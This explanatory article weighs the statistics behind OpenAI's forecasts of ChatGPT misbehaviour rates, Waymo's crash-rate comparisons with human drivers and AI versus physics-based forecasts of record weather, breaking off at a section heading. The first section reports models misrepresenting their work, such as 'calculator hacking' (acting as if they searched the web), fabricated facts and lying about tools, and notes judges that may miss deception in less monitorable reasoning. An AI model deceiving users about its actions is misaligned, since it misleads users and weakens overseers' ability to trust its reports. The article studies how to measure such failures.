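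In the card, OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower than its forecasts because ChatGPT has safeguards besides the model's own training. The measured rate was higher than forecast in 10 of the 11 categories. Some of the gap may come from a change in measurement, since GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content is 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the paper.

### What an error of 1.5 times means

Williams and colleagues calculate a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the measured rate by the smaller. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5, because the first is 1.5 times too high and the second is 1.5 times too low. They are equally far from 10 on a log scale, although the first is off by 5 and the second by 3.3.

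OpenAI's announcement gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all its forecasts, so if the true rate were 10, half of the forecasts would fall between 6.7 and 15. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median of 1.47. The announcement also mentions tail errors that are "roughly 10x larger", which could mean tenfold errors or errors ten times the median. The largest GPT-5.4 error in the paper is 21-fold, for calculator hacking.

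This measure doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, which matters for safety. Five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

The simplest benchmark for the simulation's error of 1.5 is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, this assumption gives almost the same median error, 1.53, and its largest error is only about fivefold. In the 11 categories from the system card, the median error is 1.9 for the March forecasts, 1.6 for the April forecasts and 1.5 for assuming no change.

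Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a log scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. Most of this correlation probably reflects stable differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation with measured rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the old model's rates.

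### The categories that changed

A forecast can still be useful if it shows which rates will rise. When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times between two releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. Predictions from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, were correct in 7 of the 13. The Decoder reported the 92% in its key points without mentioning that it covers only changes of at least 1.5 times.

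Over all 27 cases (nine categories of disallowed content in three releases), the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and Challenging Prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance. Leaving out small changes is reasonable, because predicting whether a rate will go from 11.3 to 11.4 has little practical use.

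But 13 cases are few. Even if they are independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 12 correct out of 13 is 64% to almost 100%. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score and Williams and colleagues counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is correct in nine of the ten remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

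Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The April forecasts predicted the right direction in all four, but the figures for the two models in the March card give the right direction in only one. The improvement to the simulation after the release therefore seems to have improved the forecasts a great deal.

The same restriction affects the comparison of rates, because it selects the categories where the no-change guess does badly. By definition, that guess is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by at least that much. The simulation was closer than the no-change guess in eight of those 11 categories and in three of the other nine.

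Nobody can apply this restriction before a release, because it depends on the outcome. A developer could instead look at the categories where the simulation predicts a rate that differs from the old model's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. GPT-5.4 had eight such categories, and the simulation was closer than the no-change guess in only four. It predicted large drops in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but both became more common.

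### Tests that moved with each correction

Williams and colleagues had registered two formal tests, one against the no-change guess and one against rates derived from Challenging Prompts. They scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the measured outcome of $K$ flags in $N$ answers:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

This is a proper scoring rule. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better. It also shows the p-value, which is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

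| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that had both favored the simulation. One made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. The other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look worse. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts from March did not convincingly beat either benchmark.

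This score gives common failures much more weight than the multiplicative error does. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low (127 against 322), which worsens its score more than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking (1.7 against 35). Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have a better average score than the no-change guess.

On a log scale, calculator hacking affects the comparison most. The geometric mean error is 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the no-change guess. Without calculator hacking, these fall to about 1.5 and 1.7. By either measure, one category can determine how good the simulation looks.

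### When the judge flags almost nothing

To keep the ratio finite when a count is zero, Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure to every count:

$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

If the judge flags none of 200,000 answers, adding half a flag to the count makes the forecast 0.25 per 100,000. If it flags none of 20,000, the forecast is 2.5 per 100,000, because with no flags the forecast depends only on the sample size. If the measured rate were then 1 per 100,000, the first forecast would be off by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 2.5. The smaller sample would look more accurate even though it contains no more information about failures. With a few dozen flags, the added half barely changes the forecast.

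Forecasts based on two or three flags are also weak. The April forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, which implies about two flags in 200,000 answers. Two flags are compatible with any rate from 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000, so chance could explain much of the gap between the forecast and the measured rate of 4.6. Chance can't explain the gap for calculator hacking, where about three flags are compatible with a rate of at most 4.4 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2.

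### Where the largest errors came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. To find out why the forecast was so low, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations with users. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation.

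This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this mismatch, but they don't test the fix on forecasts for a later ChatGPT release.

Realistic simulation is harder for agents, which read and change files as they work. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used its coding agent, Codex, another model simulated the tools' responses. A checker based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code, past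 tool responses and read-only network services. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulating model's instructions against the checker, and a simulation that the checker cannot tell from a real session can still give the wrong failure rate.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final answers, then compared the misbehaviour rates in 19 categories with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic.

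They report that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, which is a factor of about 11 ($10^{1.04}$). The table shows what errors of different sizes mean when the true rate is 10 per 100,000.

| Error | Size | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median, OpenAI's own conversations | 1.5 | 6.7 to 15 |
| Mean, WildChat, three GPT-5-series models | 2.44 | 4.1 to 24 |
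| Limit for 95% of WildChat predictions | 11 | 0.9 to 110 |

An error of a factor of 11 is small enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the rates span four orders of magnitude, but far too large to show whether a new model has doubled the rate of a failure. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

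The predictions were worst for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably explain most of that difference. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the mean error for deceptive and similar behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

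Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also have published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They had no rates from real traffic to check the ranking against. They acknowledge that the judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference.

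### What a matching forecast can miss

Comparing a forecast with real traffic tests whether the judge flags answers equally often before and after release. If the judge misses half of all failures both times, the forecast and the measured rate can match exactly while both are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues reuse judges that OpenAI had already validated, but they report the share of answers flagged without correcting for the judges' error rates, which the Rogan-Gladen formula would do.

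False alarms that occur in both the simulation and real use can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 10 harmless answers per 100,000. If the simulation produces 2 real failures per 100,000 and users later encounter 6, the forecast is too low by a factor of three. But the judge flags 12 in the simulation and 16 in real use, so the forecast appears too low by a factor of only 1.3. The false alarms also make real changes look smaller, which can push a category below the 1.5 cutoff and out of the headline comparison.

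To identify deceptive behavior, the judge relies on the model's written reasoning to infer its intent. If a new model's reasoning is harder to interpret, the judge may miss the same failures in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will still match the measured rate. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Replay also can't measure failures too rare for the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Estimating its rate would take importance sampling or extrapolation.

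New kinds of misbehavior are even harder to detect, because the judge has no instructions for them. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search for these and found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers. At that rate, 700,000 answers would contain about 20 cases, and very rarely fewer than ten. But the conclusion depends on the search finding anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence that it does is one retrospective success, in which the search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

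Finally, the replayed conversations come from the old model's users. A more capable model or a new tool may lead people to ask for different things, and replaying a single answer can't show how users would respond to it. The GPT-5 releases were similar enough that this caused only moderate errors, but that is little evidence of how large the errors would be for a release that changes what people use ChatGPT for.

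Rates also shifted while the same model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, although OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. This would reduce the error from gradual changes in how people use ChatGPT, but not from changes that begin with the release.

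## Robotaxi crash rates: severity thresholds, unreported crashes and the human benchmark

Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with real use because the same judge graded both. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is harder because companies and police forces record crashes under different rules. The largest comparison comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault and exclude freeways.

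### What companies and police record

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact. Police records contain far fewer minor crashes. Drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that only damage property.

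Ignoring this difference reverses the result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied company reports from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. After they removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. On these counts, Waymo's crash rate was 83% higher than that of human drivers.

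Teoh and colleagues then read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes for 25 of the 372 crashes and maybe for 39. If both groups are counted, Waymo's rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. If only the 25 are counted, it is 88% below. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the crashes were reportable, so a few wrong judgments could not reverse the result.

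The researchers consider their count conservative because many of the crashes in it showed no sign of police involvement. But their own figures suggest it may be too low. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. Because the "no" group is so large, these shares add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 counted as reportable. If the same shares apply to driverless Waymo cars, about 82 of their crashes involved the police, and Waymo's rate is about 60% below the human one. This is only a rough check, since police can attend a crash without filing a report.

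The human and robotaxi crash rates must also count the same thing. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles involved in a crash, so the human rate should count vehicles too. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so using crashes for the human rate would make robotaxis look almost 80% worse by comparison.

### How severe a crash has to be

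Waymo avoids most of the disagreement over minor crashes by counting only crashes above a severity threshold. The table gives the number of crashes at each threshold, calculated from the published differences and percentages. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate, because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

| Threshold | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
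|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The interval for serious injuries looks fairly narrow because it is expressed as a percentage reduction. Waymo's three serious-injury crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the human rate could be anywhere from 7 to more than 90 times Waymo's. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." For serious injuries, the human rate is an estimated 19 times Waymo's, although the interval extends below 10. At the other two thresholds, it is only about 5.5 times Waymo's.

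Waymo has so few confirmed serious crashes that three more would double the count and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo requests the police report for every crash that might be serious and counts the crash only if the report confirms it. If the report doesn't arrive before publication, Waymo lists the severity as unknown. The edition with data to December 2025 gave a 92% reduction, or 35 fewer crashes, which also implies about three serious crashes. The estimate has therefore improved because Waymo has added about 100 million miles and no confirmed serious crashes. Some of this improvement could disappear if police reports on recent crashes are still missing and later confirm that those crashes were serious.

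The result also depends on which vehicles' airbags are counted. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys is 82% below the human rate when airbags in any vehicle count, but 95% below when only those in its own vehicle do. One likely reason is that other drivers often hit Waymo's cars from behind, which may not set off the Waymo's airbags. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Counting airbags in any vehicle is the better measure because it includes harm to other people.

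Towing is a common sign of a severe crash but a poor one for robotaxis, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines 2,450 crashes from all companies that report to NHTSA. Only the automated car needed towing in 791 of them, while the other vehicle needed it in 159. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024, Jang counts 243 as severe if any tow qualifies and 119 if only a tow of the other vehicle does.

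### Adding the crashes that people did not report

Waymo corrects the human rate for unreported crashes only at the any-injury threshold. The correction assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 crashes per million miles to 2.56. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected human rate and 74% below the uncorrected one.

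The correction changes the result most where the two rates are closest. In Los Angeles, removing it lowers the reduction from 65% to 49%. Even without the correction, Waymo has the lower rate in every city.

Some correction is reasonable, because companies must report every alleged injury, while human drivers often don't report injuries. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location and that the estimate has no straightforward confidence interval. Teoh and colleagues point out that the correction also assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor crashes that companies report.

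Another way to correct the comparison is to remove minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding crashes to the human count. This leaves Waymo with 14 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.28 per million. The human rate is 1.49 per million, so Waymo's is 81% lower. The 14 exclude seven crashes with unknown injury severity. Counting those seven as injury crashes, without adding similar crashes to the human count, would lower the reduction to about 72%.

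Waymo does not adjust the human benchmark for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries because no good estimate of underreporting exists for them. Human drivers probably leave some of these unreported too, so the lack of a correction is more likely to understate Waymo's advantage than exaggerate it. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes therefore helps support the injury result.

### Weighting the streets

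Human drivers crash more often in dense city centers than in quiet suburbs, and robotaxis do much of their driving in the center. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas and calculates the human benchmark as

$$\sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Without this reweighting, $w_i$ would be the share of human miles, and the benchmark would describe where people drive instead of where the robotaxis do.

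Weighting by city alone makes little difference. In Teoh and colleagues' data, San Francisco and its surroundings account for 12% of human miles but 32% of Waymo's. Weighting the four cities' human crash rates by Waymo's miles lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's crash rate is 67% below the benchmark instead of 68%.

Weighting within a city can matter much more. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for San Francisco is 1.28 injury crashes per million miles and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's weighted human rate for San Francisco is 6.71. Without the correction for unreported crashes it is 4.56, still 3.6 times Teoh and colleagues' rate. In Phoenix the two rates are nearly equal, at 1.36 and 1.33.

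The next table shows Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, recalculated using both sets of benchmarks. It leaves out Atlanta, which Teoh and colleagues did not study.

| Human benchmark | San Francisco | Phoenix | Four cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's streets, corrected for unreported crashes | 90% | 71% | 82% |
| Waymo's streets, uncorrected | 85% | 58% | 73% |
| Whole urban area, corrected | 64% | 72% | 68% |
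| Whole urban area, uncorrected | 48% | 59% | 54% |

Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate in every row, but the two choices together raise it from 18% of the human rate to 46%. The comparison is approximate because the two sources also differ in the years and vehicle types they cover. Waymo publishes the crashes and mileage for each small area, so anyone can remove the weights exactly.

The close agreement between Waymo's 82% and Teoh and colleagues' 81% is partly a coincidence. Teoh and colleagues count fewer of Waymo's injury crashes, which makes the company look better, but they also compare San Francisco's robotaxis with drivers across a much larger and apparently safer area, which makes it look worse.

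Waymo's weighting is better for judging whether a robotaxi is safer than the people driving around it, but it adjusts only for place. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Adjusting for time of day might favor Waymo, because in Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of its reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. Adjusting for speed limits could have the opposite effect. About half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human ones. None were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where a fifth of the human crashes took place even though the study excluded freeways.

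### Company authors and company data

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind the company's figures, including *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). In their defense, Waymo says that the main papers passed peer review and that outsiders can reproduce the results from its published mileage, crash lists and benchmarks. It also argues that companies have strong reasons to report crashes fully, since NHTSA can act against those that don't.

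Independent studies have also found lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers. Besides the IIHS study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco, whose work is closer to a robotaxi's than the average motorist's driving is. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers' over about one million driverless miles. Cruise, a rival company that has since stopped operating robotaxis, had a much higher rate than the Uber drivers, so Waymo's results can't be generalized to all robotaxis.

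Even independent researchers depend on companies for the mileage and the descriptions of crashes. In 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise over its failure to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A description's wording can also affect the results even when nothing in it is false. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on the companies' descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of descriptions, though human readers may be harder to mislead.

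### Empty cars and average drivers

Robotaxis often travel without passengers, so some crashes injure nobody only because the car was empty. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty-car crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, an increase of about 40%. Raising Waymo's current injury rate by the same proportion would lower its reduction relative to the human benchmark from 82% to about 75%.

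Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a severe crash injures someone. The estimate doesn't cover how often cars crash. The airbag figures provide another check, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars also put fewer people at risk, which is a real benefit unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer than this mix of drivers "on a limited scale." Teoh and colleagues also distinguish how people drive from how well they could drive. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records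 how many miles they drive.

Researchers can set a stricter human benchmark by counting only newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, but the study can't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

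### Too few miles to judge deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles give little evidence about them. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but the chance of that at the human rate was one in three. By the rule of three, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would show a rate lower than the human one.

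Waymo has passed that distance and has been involved in a fatal crash. According to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off. At the human rate, Waymo's total mileage would produce about six fatal crashes. One fatal crash is compatible with a long-run average of up to 5.6, while two would be compatible with up to 7.2, so a single additional death could decide whether the difference is statistically significant. The expected six is also uncertain, because human drivers cover more high-speed roads.

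Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. As indirect evidence, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the system would prevent many familiar kinds of fatal crash, but the simulation can't measure deaths from mistakes only a robotaxi would make.

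### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organizations wrote the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, 2025) to make such studies easier to compare. It recommends reconciling the different reporting rules, matching the human and robotaxi data as closely as possible, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same increase of 250,000 miles per crash reduces the crash rate by 50% when it starts from 250,000, but by 25% when it starts from 750,000.

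Waymo says its methods comply with the checklist and cites its own item-by-item assessment in the appendix of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), its study of 56.7 million miles. Some of the study's authors also helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd. Teoh and Kidd's study follows several of the checklist's main recommendations by reconciling the reporting rules, matching cities and years, and counting doubtful crashes against Waymo. They acknowledge that it does not fully match the streets, because the human data cover whole urban areas.

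Following the checklist takes a lot of work. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require standard crash categories and monthly mileage for each location. Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage, and finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison can include every company, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

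## Record heat: whether AI or physics-based weather models forecast extremes better

One 2026 study found that a physics-based model forecasts record-breaking weather better than AI models do, while another found that AI models forecast record heat better than a physics-based system. The studies tested different models, but much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the forecasts. Studies of Waymo's cars, by contrast, agree that the cars crash at a lower rate than human drivers but disagree about how much lower.

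A physics-based model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. AI forecasts take far less computing and are on average about as accurate or better. Records are a harder test for AI models, because the local conditions are outside the range in the training data.

### The case for physics

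In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each small grid cell of land outside Antarctica, they found the most extreme values for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017 and counted anything more extreme in 2020 as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce thousands of heat records.

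Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The result was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones. The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a temperature went beyond the old record, the further their forecasts fell short. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that it is as if the models had "an implicit ceiling" at the values they had already seen. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quotes another author, Sebastian Engelke, as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

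Zhang and colleagues knew that looking only at records can favor a model that forecasts too many, so they ran two further tests. In the first, they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by various amounts and measured precision and recall each time. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record. In the second, they used only the cases in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES was again more accurate. These tests are their best evidence because both partly account for false alarms.

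### The case for AI

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles instead of single forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, each showing a different way the weather could develop. If 10 of 50 forecasts are above the old record, the forecast probability of a new record is 20%. The study tests two Google AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures near the ground over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The old records again come from 1979 to 2017, but each hour has its own record, so an unusually warm night can set a new one.

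For forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower (better) than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. The AI ensembles scored better at every lead time and in every region.

Wessel and colleagues also checked tail calibration, which has two conditions. First, extremes must occur as often as forecast, so if the forecast probabilities of a record add up to 100, about 100 records should occur. Second, the sizes of the extremes must match the forecasts. For example, a tenth of the records should fall in the top tenth of the forecast values that exceed the old record. For every 100 records forecast, 94 to 97 occurred for the AI ensembles and 148 for the physics ensemble. The sizes also matched well for the AI ensembles.

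### An average or one possible course of the weather

The first dispute is whether Zhang and colleagues could fairly compare HRES with single-value AI forecasts. Developers usually train these AI models to minimize squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather.

Suppose the old record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. The average is 39°C, so even a perfect forecast of the average never predicts a record, although the chance of one is 50%. A single model run gives either 36°C or 42°C. Over many such days, single runs predict as many records as actually occur, but often on the wrong days. Their average squared error is 18, compared with 9 for the forecast of 39°C.

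Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing AI and physics-based models confuses the type of forecast with its quality. Their best evidence compares HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, which uses the same physics. For record heat, HRES was warmer than that average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. Averaging forecasts is therefore enough to make a physics-based system look poor on records.

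*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shortfall grows with the size of the record for a similar reason. A forecast that correctly predicts an average of 38°C is 3°C too low on the days that reach 41°C and 4°C too low on those that reach 42°C. This pattern appears even if a model has no upper limit on the temperatures it can forecast, so it can't show that AI models are unable to forecast beyond their training data.

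The comparison is still useful to anyone who receives only a single forecast value. Someone who issues a heat warning whenever that value is above 40°C would miss more records with these AI models than with HRES. This is a limitation of the single-value forecast, and an ensemble from a similar model might not have it.

### Scoring only the days with a record

The second dispute is about which days to score. In an invented example, the old record is 40°C, and 10 of 100 similar summer days reach 41°C while the other 90 reach 35°C. Nobody can tell in advance which will be hot. One forecaster predicts the average temperature every day, another always predicts 41°C, and a third gives the true probabilities.

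| Forecast for every day | Typical error, record days only | Typical error, all days | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.6°C | 5.4°C | 1.8°C | 0.10 |
| 41°C | 0°C | 5.7°C | 0.90 |
| 10% chance of 41°C, 90% chance of 35°C | 5.4°C | 1.8°C | 0.09 |

The typical errors are root mean squared errors, and the third row uses the average of the forecast probabilities. The forecaster who always predicts 41°C has no error on the record days, because the 90 false alarms don't count. When people judge forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters can look good by always predicting disaster, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

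The last column avoids the problem by scoring every day but only the part of each forecast above the old record. It is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score,

$$\int_t^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $t$ is the old record, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the observed temperature $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 if not. The third forecaster's penalty is 0.81 on each record day and 0.01 on each other day, or 0.09 on average. This score is proper, but the true probabilities beat never expecting a record only narrowly here, because they don't separate the hot days from the others.

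Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later showed how much the choice of days matters for real forecasts. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, they scored the same 2022 forecasts from HRES and three AI models in several ways. HRES generally had the smallest squared error on days with a record. With a threshold-weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

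For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES, a physics-based model, forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. HRES is better for someone who must avoid missing a heatwave, and Aurora is better for someone for whom each false alarm causes serious problems.

HRES forecast too many heat records, but about as many cold and wind records as occurred. The AI models forecast between a tenth and half as many cold and wind records as occurred. However, 46% of the cold records and 62% of the wind records that HRES forecast were false alarms, and scoring only the days when records occurred leaves these out.

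The threshold-weighted squared error is not neutral either. With a record of 40°C, the penalty is 3 for forecasting 41°C when the temperature reaches 39°C, but 1 for forecasting 39°C when it reaches 41°C. Like ordinary squared error, it also favors models trained to forecast the average. Biegert and colleagues therefore assessed the forecasts' information and calibration separately. All the models had roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and the rankings changed mainly because the scores penalized calibration errors differently. This seems at odds with the higher precision that Zhang and colleagues found for HRES. One possible reason is that their main comparison checked HRES and the AI models against different data.

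### Where an ensemble's advantage comes from

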